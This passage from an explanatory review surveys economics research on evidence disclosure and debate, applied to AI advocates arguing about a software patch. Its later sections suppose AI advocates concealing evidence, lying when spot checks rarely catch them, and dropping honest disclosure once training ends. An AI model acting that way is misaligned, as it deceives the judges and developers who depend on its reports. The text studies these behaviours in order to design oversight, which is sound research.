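With an opponent present, each advocate shows only conclusive evidence. A supporter with a report of 0.7 would still earn 0.34 by showing it, but staying silent earns 0.464 on average. The supporter expects the opponent to produce conclusive evidence only about 7 percent of the time, and otherwise both sides are silent and the judge stays at 0.5. The judge now learns the truth in 24 percent of cases and nothing in the rest, so its average error rises to 0.19.

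Lowering the cost of disclosure can cause the same harm. If the cost is 0.38 instead of 0.36, there is an equilibrium in which the opponent never shows anything, because its payoff would be 0.62 even with conclusive evidence, and 0.627 if it stayed silent. The supporter then behaves as if it were alone and shows its 0.7s, so the judge's error falls back to 0.1864. Cutting the cost from 0.38 to 0.36 leads the opponent to disclose again, which raises the judge's error.

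The loss in these examples is only about 2 percent and depends on carefully chosen numbers. Even if the judge expected the supporter to show its 0.7s, a supporter holding a 0.7 would get 0.3414 by staying silent, barely more than the 0.34 it would get by disclosing. In the uniform example with a cost of 0.1, the threshold rises only from 0.44 to 0.46, and the judge still gains from hearing the opponent. The examples show that competition can backfire, but not how often it does.

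Emons and Fluet (2019) reach a similar conclusion about opposed parties who pay to communicate. The parties leave some information undisclosed, and the decision maker can sometimes do better by committing not to listen to one of them. In a related model of costly falsification, Emons and Fluet find that the arbiter hears both parties when the fixed cost of testifying is low, one when it is intermediate, and neither when it is high. Free information from another source can also hurt a judge who faces a single advocate with a disclosure cost, because the advocate responds by disclosing less.

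### Lying at a cost

If advocates can misreport but are penalized for it, two opponents who know the same facts no longer guarantee that the judge learns the truth. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) studies two such senders, who privately report a number to a decision maker. In the patch example, the number is a quality score, and the judge wants to approve the patch if the score is zero or more. Both advocates know the true score. An advocate loses no points for a true report, and for a false one loses points equal to the distance between the report and the truth. The supporter gains 1 point from approval, and the opponent gains 1 from rejection.

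Truthful reporting by both sides is not an equilibrium. Suppose the judge gives the two reports equal weight and approves when their average is at least zero. An opponent who expects the supporter to report a true score of 1/4 can then win by reporting slightly less than −1/4, at a cost of only about half a point. The supporter can block this lie by exaggerating, but if the opponent then gives up, the exaggeration was unnecessary.

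When the score is 1/4, each side tells the truth half the time in equilibrium. The rest of the time, the supporter reports a number drawn uniformly at random between 1/4 and 3/4, and the opponent one between −3/4 and −1/4. The judge wrongly rejects the patch whenever the opponent lies and its report is further from zero than the supporter's. The opponent lies half the time and wins three quarters of those times, so the judge is wrong in 37.5 percent of cases. The same reasoning gives an error rate of 18 percent at a score of 0.4 and zero from 0.5 upward, where the cost of a successful lie would be at least as large as the possible gain.

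The game also has equilibria in which the judge never makes a mistake. In one, the opponent always tells the truth, while the supporter reports 1 whenever the true score is between 0 and 1. The judge approves only if the supporter reports at least 1. A supporter with a bad patch doesn't make that report because it would lose more than 1 point by doing so.

Vaccari objects to this equilibrium because of what the judge would have to believe if both advocates truthfully reported 1/4. The supporter keeps exaggerating only if the judge would reject the patch after those reports. To reject it, the judge must suspect that the score is negative, which would mean that the opponent had incurred a cost to make a bad patch look good. A more natural explanation is that the supporter has stopped exaggerating and the opponent is telling the truth as usual. A judge who reasoned this way would approve the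 patch, so the supporter could avoid the cost of exaggerating and the equilibrium would collapse.

Vaccari proves that every equilibrium with perfect verdicts has this weakness. None survives if the judge must, where possible, attribute an unexpected pair of reports to a deviation by just one advocate, and none survives if there is a tiny chance that the judge misreads a report. The equilibria that do survive reveal only part of the truth. This result depends on the judge having only two possible verdicts. Vaccari notes that Emons and Fluet found a robust equilibrium with full revelation in a 2009 model where the decision maker could choose any number. Both sides exaggerated, but the decision maker could correct for the exaggeration.

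Letting the advocates speak in turn, and in public, can restore truthful reports even when there are only two verdicts. Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, calls this arrangement public advocacy. The first report sets the burden of proof for the second speaker. In the patch game, for example, the judge could accept a supporter's report of 1/4 unless the opponent replied with −3/4 or lower. If the true score is 1/4, that reply would cost the opponent at least the 1 point it could win. If the true score is −0.1 and the supporter still reports 1/4, the reply costs the opponent only 0.65, so the opponent makes it and the supporter bears the cost of a failed lie. The supporter therefore tells the truth, the opponent has no reason to lie, and neither bears a misreporting cost.

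Vaccari compares simple arrangements, defined only by whether the senders' biases agree and whether their reports are public, and finds that only public advocacy yields correct decisions without wasteful lying and also withstands collusion. Consulting several senders in private can also yield correct decisions without wasteful lying, but the senders can undermine this by discussing their reports beforehand.

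The order of speaking also matters for the comparison between courts. Shin suspected that the advantage of hearing two opposed parties over an investigating arbitrator depended on evidence being verifiable. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022), which uses an earlier version of the costly talk model, confirms this suspicion by showing that the investigating arbitrator may do better when the parties report simultaneously and can lie at a cost.

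### When evidence is cheaper for the side that is right

Costs can also help a judge who takes evidence at face value. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model a civil trial in which both sides pay to produce statistical evidence and the jury treats what it sees as a random sample. Although the jury starts out biased, it reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

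In *Strategic behavior at trial*, Botelho (2001) explains the model with coin flips, where heads favour the plaintiff and tails the defendant. Test runs of the patch work the same way. In this example, the patch passes 70 percent of possible runs, both advocates know this, and the judge wants to estimate the figure. An advocate loses 1 point for each run they make. The supporter shows only passes and gains 1 point for each percentage point on the judge's estimate. The opponent shows only failures and loses the same number of points that the supporter gains from the estimate.

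A pass costs the supporter 1/0.7 points on average, or about 1.4, while a failure costs the opponent 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If the judge has seen h passes and f failures, one more pass raises its estimate, h/(h + f), by roughly f/(h + f)², and one more failure lowers it by roughly h/(h + f)². Each side stops when the next item is worth only what it costs:

100f/(h + f)² = 1/0.7 and 100h/(h + f)² = 1/0.3

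Dividing the second equation by the first gives h/f = 0.7/0.3, so the judge's estimate is exactly 70 percent. If we ignore the need for whole numbers, the supporter shows 14.7 passes and the opponent shows 6.3 failures, each after 21 runs. The selected evidence has the same proportions as an honest sample.

The judge's initial bias does not affect the estimate as long as the advocates can offset it. If the judge begins as though it had already seen five passes and one failure, the supporter adds only 9.7 passes and the opponent 5.3 failures, so the totals and the estimate are the same as before. But if the judge begins as though it had seen 20 passes and one failure, the advocates cannot fully offset the bias. The supporter shows nothing, the opponent stops after about 3.5 failures, and the estimate is 82 percent.

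Farmer and Pecorino (2000) argue in *Does jury bias matter?* that when the jury has a strong bias, the quality of the cases that plaintiffs file and defendants contest tends to fall. The English rule, under which the loser pays the winner's legal costs, may worsen the effects of a strong bias.

They also object to the form of the bias. Froeb and Kobayashi's jury starts with some imaginary evidence, which real evidence can outweigh. A jury might instead give extra weight to every item from one side. If the patch judge counts each pass twice, the two sides still produce 7 passes for every 3 failures, so the estimate is 14/17, or 82 percent, however much evidence they show. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino also let the jury's response depend on the scale of the evidence, and that adversarial presentation can then increase the original bias.

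Unequal costs distort the result even if the judge is unbiased. Halving the supporter's cost per run doubles the ratio of passes to failures, which again moves the estimate to 82 percent. Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, find the same kind of bias in a model where the parties search for evidence one item at a time and the court treats their submissions evenhandedly. To avoid this distortion, the side that is right must have cheaper evidence because it is right rather than because it has a larger budget.

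The correction also does not carry over to every kind of argument. In *Adversarial Decision Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) study parties who offer competing interpretations of the evidence. The court's decisions favour the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation, but this bias disappears as the amount of evidence grows or the court gets better at telling which interpretation is more likely.

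### Penalties for AI advocates that withhold evidence

None of these papers models AI systems, so applying them to penalties for AI advocates requires inference. The patch example suggests that a large enough penalty would make a system disclose everything. If the supporter holds a report with probability 0.75, an expected penalty of 0.5 is enough when there is no opponent. A penalty of 0.375 is enough when an opponent with separate evidence faces the same rule, because each system's disclosure encourages the other's. Silence would then mean that a system had nothing to show, so the judge could leave its belief at 0.5 instead of lowering it to 1/3.

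These are expected penalties, so the less likely detection is, the larger the actual penalty has to be. A developer who discovers one in ten withheld reports would have to impose a penalty of 5 points on a lone supporter, five times the difference between no confidence in the patch and complete confidence. The penalty also has to outweigh any disadvantage of disclosing. For example, training that rewards short answers would offset part of it. The penalty would have to be larger still for a system whose goals include getting the patch deployed as well as winning the debate.

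A developer could avoid the problem of detection by penalising all silence. In the model, this leads to the same disclosures but also punishes systems that have no evidence to disclose. If systems could fabricate evidence at some cost, the penalty would give them a reason to do so.

Heavy penalties may also discourage systems from looking for evidence. With no penalty, a supporter who has privately run the test averages 0.56 and one who has not gets 1/3, so testing is worth about 0.22. A penalty of 0.1 reduces this to 0.19. With a penalty of 0.5, the supporter averages 0.5 whether or not it has run the test, because the judge now believes that a silent supporter is hiding nothing. The supporter would then skip the test if it took even slight effort or expense. A developer who relies on penalties may therefore have to require the tests as well.

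The effects of penalties are harder to predict when both debaters can see the same logs, as two copies of one model might. With concealment costs, disclosure by one advocate encourages disclosure by the other, but this result assumes that they have separate evidence. Kartik and colleagues find no general answer for opposed advocates who share evidence.

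## Spot checks and rules announced in advance

An advocate that hides nothing may still give the judge more to verify than time allows. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the advocate makes claims about two facts, and the judge can check only one. The claims are cheap talk, but they can help the judge decide which fact to check. The judge also commits to a rule, announced in advance, for responding to whatever the advocate says.

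In the patch example, suppose each patch has a security score and a speed score. Each score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and neither predicts the other. The patch deserves approval if the scores add up to at least 1. The advocate knows both scores and always wants approval. The judge can measure one score and wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible.

### Why one check leaves errors

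No rule can guarantee the right verdict on all three of these patches.

| Patch | Security | Speed | Deserves approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | No |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | No |

Suppose A's advocate says whatever gives A its best chance. The judge may choose its response at random, but every response leads to an error on at least one patch.

- If the judge rejects without measuring anything, it wrongly rejects A.
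- If the judge approves without measuring anything, the advocates for B and C can win by saying the same thing.
- If the judge measures security, it finds 0.6 for both A and B. Either it wrongly rejects A, or B's advocate can win by saying what A's advocate said.
- If the judge measures speed, it has the same problem with A and C.

The probabilities of error on A, B and C must therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle because the three cases form an L when plotted on a grid. It applies to any deserving case and any two undeserving cases that each share one of its values.

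The best a judge can do while ignoring the advocate is to measure one score, say security, and approve if it is at least 1/2. This judge is wrong about a quarter of all patches. The judge can reduce the error rate to 1/6 by asking the advocate to point to a score above 2/3, measuring that score and approving if the claim is true. The remaining errors are of three kinds, each affecting 1/18 of patches. The judge approves some patches that are secure but far too slow, approves some that are fast but far too insecure, and rejects some with two middling scores that add up to more than 1.

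By the L-principle, no other rule has a lower error rate. If a deserving patch has both scores below 2/3, lowering either score by 1/3 produces an undeserving patch, so the original and the two lowered versions form a trio like A, B and C. The deserving patches in these trios make up 1/18 of all patches, and the errors in each trio add up to at least 1, so the trios contribute at least 1/18 to the error rate. Glazer and Rubinstein find two more sets of trios of the same size, with no patch appearing in more than one trio. The total error rate is therefore at least 3/18, or 1/6, even if the judge chooses checks at random.

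### When to check at random

The judge could ask for both scores instead of demanding one high score, then toss a coin to decide which to measure and approve the patch if the measured score matches the claim. An advocate for an undeserving patch would then have to lie about at least one score, and a lie about only one would go undetected half the time. In the patch example this is no better than ignoring the advocate, because half of all patches are undeserving and the judge would approve half of those.

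Random checks work better when neither fact means much without the other. Glazer and Rubinstein give the example of a lawyer who argues that a suspect should be released because two witnesses contradict each other. The judge has time to investigate only one witness. Suppose each witness names one of ten possible times, with all 100 combinations equally likely, and the suspect deserves release if the times differ. The judge asks the lawyer what each witness said and checks one at random. The lawyer needs to lie only in the ten cases where the times match, and succeeds in half of them, so the judge makes 5 errors per 100 cases. With the best rule that doesn't use randomness, the judge makes 9. One such rule lets the lawyer win by producing a witness who named any time except the earliest, which is possible in nine of the ten cases where the times match.

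Random checks can also do better than fixed rules when there are more facts. Suppose a patch must pass at least two of three tests, with an even chance of passing each, and the judge can verify one result. If the advocate names two tests it says the patch passed and the judge verifies one of them at random, the error rate is 3/16, compared with 1/4 for the best fixed rule.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, with two facts, a fixed demand is as good as any other rule if all cases are equally likely, a higher value of either fact never weakens the case, and a case midway between two undeserving ones is also undeserving. The patch with two scores meets all three conditions. With two facts and finitely many possible cases, the judge never needs a random device more complicated than a fair coin.

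Two rules with the same error rate can produce different kinds of error. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, both facts take values from 1 to 5, and the request deserves approval if they add up to 6, 8 or 10. A random check and a demand for a 5 each lead to 8 errors in 25 cases. The random check's errors are all wrongful approvals, while the demand for a 5 leads to four wrongful approvals and four wrongful rejections. A judge who worries more about approving unsafe patches than about rejecting good ones should prefer the demand for a 5.

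With two facts, the best rule has an error rate of at most 1/3. Let d be the share of cases that deserve approval. A judge who rejects everything errs with probability d. A judge who checks at random accepts every deserving case and at most half of the others, and so errs with probability at most (1 − d)/2. Rejecting everything meets the bound if d is at most 1/3, and checking at random meets it if d is larger. In some problems, no rule does better than 1/3. For example, each fact might take one of three values, with all nine combinations equally likely and only matching pairs deserving approval. The nine cases then divide into three separate trios, each of which must contain at least one error, so the error rate is at least 1/3.

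This guarantee weakens as the number of facts grows. If there are ten facts and the judge can still check only one, an advocate who lies about a single fact escapes a random check 90 percent of the time. The same two rules then guarantee only an error rate of at most 9/19, or about 47 percent.

### Whether the judge has to commit

An announced rule is useful only if the judge will follow it. In the patch example, the judge would want to follow the 2/3 rule even if it had not promised to. Suppose the advocate always points to the higher score. If the judge measures exactly 2/3, the other score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so it has an even chance of reaching the 1/3 needed for approval. If the judge measures more than 2/3, approval is more likely to be right than wrong. If it measures less, rejection is more likely to be right. The judge would not gain by measuring the lower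 score instead, because its error rate would still be 1/6.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, with two facts and finitely many cases, some best rule is always part of an equilibrium in which the judge has made no promise. In that equilibrium, advocates with undeserving cases spread their lies in a way that leaves the judge willing to check as planned. In the witness example, the lawyer is equally likely to have lied about either witness, so the judge has no reason to replace the coin toss with a deliberate choice.

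Commitment never hurts a judge, because the judge can always announce what it would have done anyway. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) describes a broad class of disclosure games in which commitment does not help either. In the paper's example, a dean wants a professor's salary to be as close as possible to the professor's worth, while the professor wants it to be as high as possible. Half of the professors have no evidence of their worth and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejected paper, and are worth 30.

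Without commitment, professors with good evidence show it and earn 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the silent professors are worth 50 on average, and the dean pays them 50. To get professors to show bad evidence, the dean would have to promise at least as much for it as for silence. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none. If the dean paid more for bad evidence than for silence, lowering the salary for bad evidence or raising the salary for silence would bring pay closer to what the professors are worth. So the dean does best to pay both groups the same, and the best such salary is 50, which is what they get without commitment.

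Hart and colleagues also use the argument to question the American rule that judges and juries may not hold a defendant's refusal to provide information against them. If the only aim is to match the verdict to the facts, a promise to ignore silence cannot help, so Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should allow adverse inferences. Their model does not include other purposes of the right to remain silent, such as protecting people from coercion.

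### Truth-leaning equilibrium

The dean's problem becomes harder if some professors have mixed evidence. Suppose 20 percent have only good evidence and are worth 102, while 5 percent have both an acceptance and a rejection and are worth 42. The other groups stay the same. In one equilibrium, these two groups show their good evidence and earn 90, their average worth, and everyone else earns 50. In another, nobody shows anything and the dean pays everyone 60. If a professor showed an acceptance, the dean would assume the professor was probably hiding a rejection and would pay less than 60. Since nobody ever shows one, the dean never learns that this assumption is wrong.

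Hart and colleagues rule out such outcomes by giving the whole truth a slight advantage. In what they call a truth-leaning equilibrium, advocates show everything when no other choice would get them a better result. If an advocate unexpectedly shows some evidence, the judge assumes that it is all the advocate has. A professor who produced an acceptance would then earn 102, so universal silence would no longer be an equilibrium.

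They prove that all truth-leaning equilibria lead to the same rewards, which are also the rewards under the best rule a judge could commit to. The proof assumes that advocates can show all their evidence or withhold any part of it that would let them pass for someone with less, and that they all want the highest possible reward. It also assumes that, whatever the judge believes, the judge considers one reward best and the judge's payoff falls steadily as the reward moves away from that level in either direction. A judge who wants to minimise squared error satisfies this last condition.

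Hart and colleagues report that Sher (2011) extended Glazer and Rubinstein's finding to judges with more than two possible actions. The extension requires the judge's payoff to be concave, meaning that a middling reward is at least as good for the judge as a gamble with the same average. The best outcome the judge can get by committing to a rule is then also an equilibrium outcome without commitment, but usually one of several. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, find that the judge needs neither commitment nor randomisation in a class of problems with several advocates.

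### A case where a promised coin toss helps

Commitment can help when the judge dislikes compromise, as in this example adapted from Hart and colleagues. A manager can install a patch on none, half or all of a company's machines, and the advocate wants it on as many as possible. Half of all patches suit only half the machines, and their advocates have a report that says so. The other patches change a file format, so installing them everywhere or nowhere is better than installing them on half the machines, and their advocates have no report. The manager's payoffs are as follows.

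| | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a report | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Patch without a report | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If the manager doesn't commit to a rule in advance, it installs the patch everywhere when it sees no report, so advocates hide their reports and the manager averages 0.5 points. If the manager promises to install the patch on half the machines when it sees a report and on none when it doesn't, advocates show their reports and the manager averages 1 point.

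The manager does better still by promising to install a patch on half the machines if it sees a report, and otherwise to toss a coin between all and none. An advocate who cares only about the average number of machines patched does equally well by showing a report or hiding it, so a slightly better offer for showing it would be enough to get it shown. The manager gets 0 from patches with reports and an average of 2.5 from the others, for an overall average of 1.25.

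The manager has to commit to the coin toss because it will later want to skip the toss. If an advocate stays silent under this rule, the manager knows there is no report and would rather install the patch everywhere. But if advocates expected the manager to do that, they would hide their reports again. The judge in the witness example has no reason to skip the coin toss, because it only decides which witness to check.

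### Choosing among equilibria

Even when one equilibrium gives the judge as much as commitment would, the players may end up in a different one. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, object that most of the literature deals with this by selecting the equilibrium best for the judge. Sometimes that equilibrium relies on the judge interpreting silence in an implausible way.

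In their example, an incumbent politician knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the voter. The two possibilities are equally likely, and the incumbent can either prove which is true or say nothing. The voter gets 1 for electing the right challenger, 0 for electing the wrong one and 0.9 for re-electing the incumbent, who cares only about staying in office. In the equilibrium that is best for the voter, the voter always learns the truth and the incumbent always loses. This requires the voter to respond to silence by being at least 90 percent confident that one particular challenger is the right one, even though the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent whichever challenger is right.

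The incumbent could break this equilibrium by announcing that they will say nothing whatever the truth is, so the voter should keep to even odds. The voter would have good reason to believe this, because the announcement would benefit the incumbent in both cases. The voter would then re-elect the incumbent and get 0.9 instead of 1.

Gieczewski and Titova turn this reasoning into a general test. They treat each body of evidence an advocate might hold as a separate type of advocate. An equilibrium fails the test if some group of types could announce a new joint strategy that only they would be able and willing to follow, and all of them would gain once the judge understood who had joined. Equilibria that pass are called coalition-proof. In the election example, only the equilibrium in which the advocate stays silent passes, so the judge's best equilibrium fails.

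In Hart and colleagues' setting, however, every truth-leaning equilibrium passes the test. If a group of types pools its evidence, the dean pays each member roughly the group's average worth, so the group gains only if that average exceeds what each member already earns. But types who hide evidence already earn more than they are worth. Types who show everything earn the average worth of themselves and their imitators, who would join any group that offered more. No group can therefore have an average high enough to benefit all its members. Gieczewski and Titova also show that no other outcome passes if no two groups of types have exactly the same pooled payoff. This supports the judge's best equilibrium without assuming any preference for truth.

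The answer does not extend to every judge. Coalition-proof equilibria may not exist, even with only three types of advocate. And when a judge can only approve or reject, more than one equilibrium may pass the test. In the earlier example, the judge approves a patch if its probability of being safe is at least 0.6. Full disclosure passes the test because advocates with reports above 0.6 already win, so they have no reason to join a new group, and the rest cannot reach an average of 0.6 without them. The equilibrium in which the claim "s is at least 0.2" wins also passes, because everyone who loses has a report below 0.2, but it is much worse for the judge.

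With such judges, a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist, as Jiang (2020) shows in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*. Suppose an aircraft design is equally likely to be good or bad, and the manufacturer has evidence of faults in two thirds of bad designs. The regulator approves a design only if it is at least two-thirds likely to be good. If manufacturers reveal all faults, a design with no revealed faults is 75 percent likely to be good and the regulator approves it, so manufacturers would rather hide the faults. If they hide them all, that likelihood falls to 50 percent and the regulator rejects every design. Hiding faults then gains nothing, so truth-leaning manufacturers would reveal them, which leaves no truth-leaning equilibrium.

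Jiang solves this by assuming that manufacturers are slightly unsure how strict the regulator is. Silence then always has some chance of winning approval, so manufacturers have no reason to disclose faults. They hide every fault, and the regulator almost always rejects.

### Who should choose what to check

In the Glazer and Rubinstein model, a judge should do equally well whether it chooses which fact to check or lets the advocate choose which to show. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) proved this for a judge who commits to the best rule. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested the prediction on 192 people at the University of Nottingham, without letting the judges commit.

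Each sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The receiver then saw one card and accepted or rejected the hand. In half the sessions the receiver chose which card to see, and in the other half the sender chose. Senders earned a point whenever the receiver accepted, and receivers earned a point for each correct decision. Everyone played 30 rounds with changing partners.

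In theory, the best rule is to accept only when the visible card is 7 or higher. If senders respond to this rule as well as they can, the receiver judges 66 of the 81 possible hands correctly, or 81 percent. Burdea and colleagues also calculated how receivers would have done against the senders' actual behaviour if they had accepted only when the sender claimed a good hand and the visible card was at least 7. When receivers chose the card, they would also have checked the one with the higher claimed value and rejected the hand if the card did not match the claim. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

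| | Sender chose the card | Receiver chose the card |
|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 76.7% | 78.2% |
| Rule based on the theory | 82.2% | 84.8% |
| Best possible reply to these senders | 82.7% | 85.3% |

The actual results in the two treatments did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so letting senders choose did receivers no measurable harm. But receivers made different mistakes in each treatment. When senders chose, those who had claimed a good hand showed the higher card 96 percent of the time. Receivers then had to decide whether that card was high enough, and they accepted more than 40 percent of the hands that showed a 6, which they should have rejected. When receivers chose, they checked the higher claim only 65 percent of the time. But their checks exposed a false claim in 30 percent of the hands that senders had described as good, and about 90 percent of the hands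 with exposed lies were bad.

The rule would have done better than its theoretical 81 percent because some senders did not exploit it fully. They truthfully reported just under 20 percent of bad hands, and some lied about the higher card when lying about the lower one would have been safer. A judge who uses the advocate's claims as well as the evidence can benefit from such honesty and mistakes. The theory of best rules leaves out this benefit because it assumes that advocates exploit a rule fully.

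### Commitment and reluctance to lie

*Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment* (Osun and Ozbay, 2025) tested whether announcing a rule helps, which Burdea and colleagues did not. It used a simple game of the kind that Hart and colleagues describe. One participant had evidence about their own performance and could disclose or withhold it. A second participant set the first's reward, either after seeing what was disclosed or by committing beforehand to a reward for each possible disclosure and for disclosing nothing. The theory predicts the same outcome either way, but the outcomes differed in the experiment. According to Bates White's summary of the study, commitment raised the average reward of participants with evidence and let those setting rewards judge them more accurately.

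Osun and Ozbay attribute the difference to lying aversion. Some people will reveal bad evidence even if doing so leaves them worse off, because they dislike concealing it. A judge can use this by promising to treat bad evidence only a little worse than silence.

The dean's original problem shows how much commitment could matter. Suppose professors dislike hiding bad evidence as much as losing 10 in salary. Without commitment, a professor who reveals bad evidence earns 30 and one who hides it earns at least 50, so they all still hide it. With commitment, the dean can offer about 43 for bad evidence and 53 for silence, a gap just small enough to make professors willing to reveal it. The dean's average squared error falls from 150 to about 67. The dean has to commit to these salaries in advance because, once a professor reveals bad evidence, paying 30 would be more accurate.

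Training an AI advocate with a fixed reward rule resembles this kind of commitment, because the developer sets the rule before the system acts and the system adapts to it over many episodes. The developer could therefore set a larger reward for revealing bad evidence than a judge would want to give after seeing that evidence. But the system learns about the rule only through the rewards it receives. If spot checks seldom catch its lies, or the grader makes systematic mistakes, the system may learn behaviour the rule was not meant to encourage. The commitment also ends with training, unless the people who later use the system's evidence follow the same rule. A system that recognises this change may stop revealing bad evidence.

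## Debates in which the judge hears only a few items

When two opposed advocates know the same facts, a judge who takes evidence at face value reaches the truth if either advocate can show all of it. A judge with little time may hear only a few items from each side. Its accuracy then depends on when each advocate speaks and on how the judge interprets each advocate's choice of what to show.

### Five facts and two arguments

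*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) analyses a small case completely. In terms of the patch example, each of five independent tests is equally likely to favour the supporter or the opponent, and the patch deserves approval if at least three favour it. Both advocates know all the results, but each can show only those that favour its own side. A judge with time for three results could ask the supporter for three and never make a mistake, but this judge has time for only two, so it announces a rule for responding to them. The table shows the best rule for each procedure and how many of the 32 equally likely cases it gets wrong.

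| Procedure | The judge approves the patch if | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The supporter shows two results | both come from tests 1 to 3, or both from tests 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Each side shows one result at the same time | the opponent's test is not next to the supporter's, with the tests arranged in a circle | 5 |
| The supporter shows one result and the opponent replies | the opponent fails to give one of the replies listed below | 3 |

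If the supporter could win by showing any two results, the judge would wrongly approve all ten patches with exactly two favourable tests. Dividing the tests into groups prevents six of these mistakes. It never leads the judge to reject a good patch, because a supporter with three favourable results always has two in the same group. When both sides speak at once, in ten cases each has to guess what the other will show, and the wrong side wins half the time.

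The best rule for speaking in turn looks arbitrary.

| Supporter's opening | Replies that win for the opponent |
|---|---|
| Test 1 | Test 2 |
| Test 2 | Test 3 or test 5 |
| Test 3 | Test 4 |
| Test 4 | Test 2 or test 5 |
| Test 5 | Test 1 or test 4 |

A supporter who opens with test 1 wins if test 2 also favours the patch, because the opponent then has no good reply. A supporter who opens with test 2 wins only if tests 3 and 5 favour the patch too. The judge wrongly approves the patch when only tests 1 and 2 favour it, or only tests 3 and 4. It wrongly rejects the patch when only tests 1, 3 and 5 favour it.

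No other rule for speaking in turn does better. The supporter wins with a given opening only if they also hold every result that the opponent could have used in reply, so any rule amounts to a list of at most five winning combinations. A winning combination of only one test causes five mistakes by itself. A winning pair causes one wrongful approval but covers three of the ten cases in which exactly three tests favour the patch, while a winning trio covers only one. With two pairs and three trios, the rule covers at most nine of those ten cases, so it makes at least three mistakes. With fewer pairs it leaves more good patches uncovered, and with more pairs it makes at least three wrongful approvals.

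### Why the same fact can be a strong reply or a weak one

All five tests carry equal weight, and the result of one gives no information about the others. Even so, under the best rule, there are pairs of tests in which neither is a good reply to the other. The supporter wins if they open with test 1 and the opponent replies with test 3, and also if they open with test 3 and the opponent replies with test 1. Tests 4 and 5 are each a good reply to the other, so the opponent wins in either order.

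The judge wants to follow its rule even if it has not promised to, because a reply also reveals which better reply the opponent could not give. If the opponent answers test 1 with test 3, the judge can infer that test 2 favours the patch. Tests 1 and 2 then favour the patch and test 3 does not, so the patch deserves approval in three of the four remaining cases. If the opponent answers with test 2, the judge can infer that the supporter had no unanswerable opening, since the supporter would have used one. The chance that the patch deserves approval is then only 20 percent.

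Glazer and Rubinstein prove that under every rule with only three mistakes, there are some pairs of tests in which neither test answers the other. This is because such a rule can contain at most eight successful replies, but there are ten pairs.

They also asked students at Tel Aviv University which replies they found persuasive. In one question, the student argues that education has improved in most capital cities, and an opponent proves that it has declined in Bangkok. The student can prove that it has improved in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels, but has time for only one. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21 percent chose any other city. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78 percent of another 62 students chose Brussels. The students may have assumed that nearby cities resemble each other, so a further question used expert reports on two television channels'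 programmes for each weekday. About 69 percent of 58 students thought that Wednesday's report was a better reply to Tuesday's report than Thursday's report was.

These surveys show that people treat a distant reply as weaker, which may be a mistake or a useful habit of reading it as an admission. People don't use the table above, which is hard to put into words. In a later note, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein work out how well a judge can do with simpler vocabularies. If the five facts lie in a row and the rule can only distinguish neighbours from non-neighbours, the best rule requires the opponent to reply with a neighbour and makes five mistakes. If the rule can only distinguish two categories, one with three facts and one with two, the minimum is seven mistakes. If it can only distinguish facts ranked above the supporter's from facts ranked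 below it, the minimum is ten.

The judge can avoid all mistakes if advocates may make claims they do not prove. Suppose the supporter names three tests and claims they favour the patch, and the opponent wins by showing that one of them does not. A supporter with three favourable results names those, and nobody can refute it. A supporter with fewer must include a false claim, which the opponent exposes. The judge looks at no more than one piece of evidence. Lipman's example about damages works in the same way.

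*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a far more general result about how many bits of a debate transcript a judge must inspect to reach the correct decision. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the length of the input. If a circuit of a million logic gates could compute the answer, about 23 bits are enough. However, the debaters may have to write a great deal, and the result applies to debaters who argue as well as possible.

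### Debates that reveal one feature at a time

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* returns to advocates who can only show facts, but its judge takes those facts at face value. In its "feature debates", the world is a long list of features and the question has an answer between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a patch is safe. Two debaters each give an answer, then take turns truthfully revealing N features each. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins, and the debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the true answer.

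If the answer depends on at most N features, the error is zero, because either debater can reveal all of them. With one more feature, the error can be large. Suppose a patch is safe only if all its modules are sound, the judge initially gives each module a 10 percent chance of being sound, and each debater can show five facts. If the patch has five modules, all sound, the supporter shows all five and the judge is certain it is safe. If it has six, all sound, the supporter shows five and the opponent uses its turns on irrelevant facts. The judge then gives the patch a 10 percent chance of being safe, so each debater's best strategy is to answer 10 percent, and the error is 0.9.

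The judge fails here because it is naive as well as short of time. A judge that asked why the opponent had spent five turns on irrelevant facts would conclude that the sixth module was sound, because the opponent would have won the debate by pointing out a fault there.

The example also favors whichever side has the simpler case, because a single faulty module would prove the patch unsafe. *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* (Blanchenay, 2010) describes a model by Levy and Razin in which simplicity matters even though neither side is right or wrong. Two advocates bid for a decision maker's two slots of attention. One proposal needs one slot to be understood and the other needs both. The simple proposal always wins if the advocates bid for the slots one at a time, and wins three quarters of the time if they bid for both at once. With more than three slots, the complicated proposal can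 have the advantage, provided the decision maker is likely enough to prefer it after understanding both.

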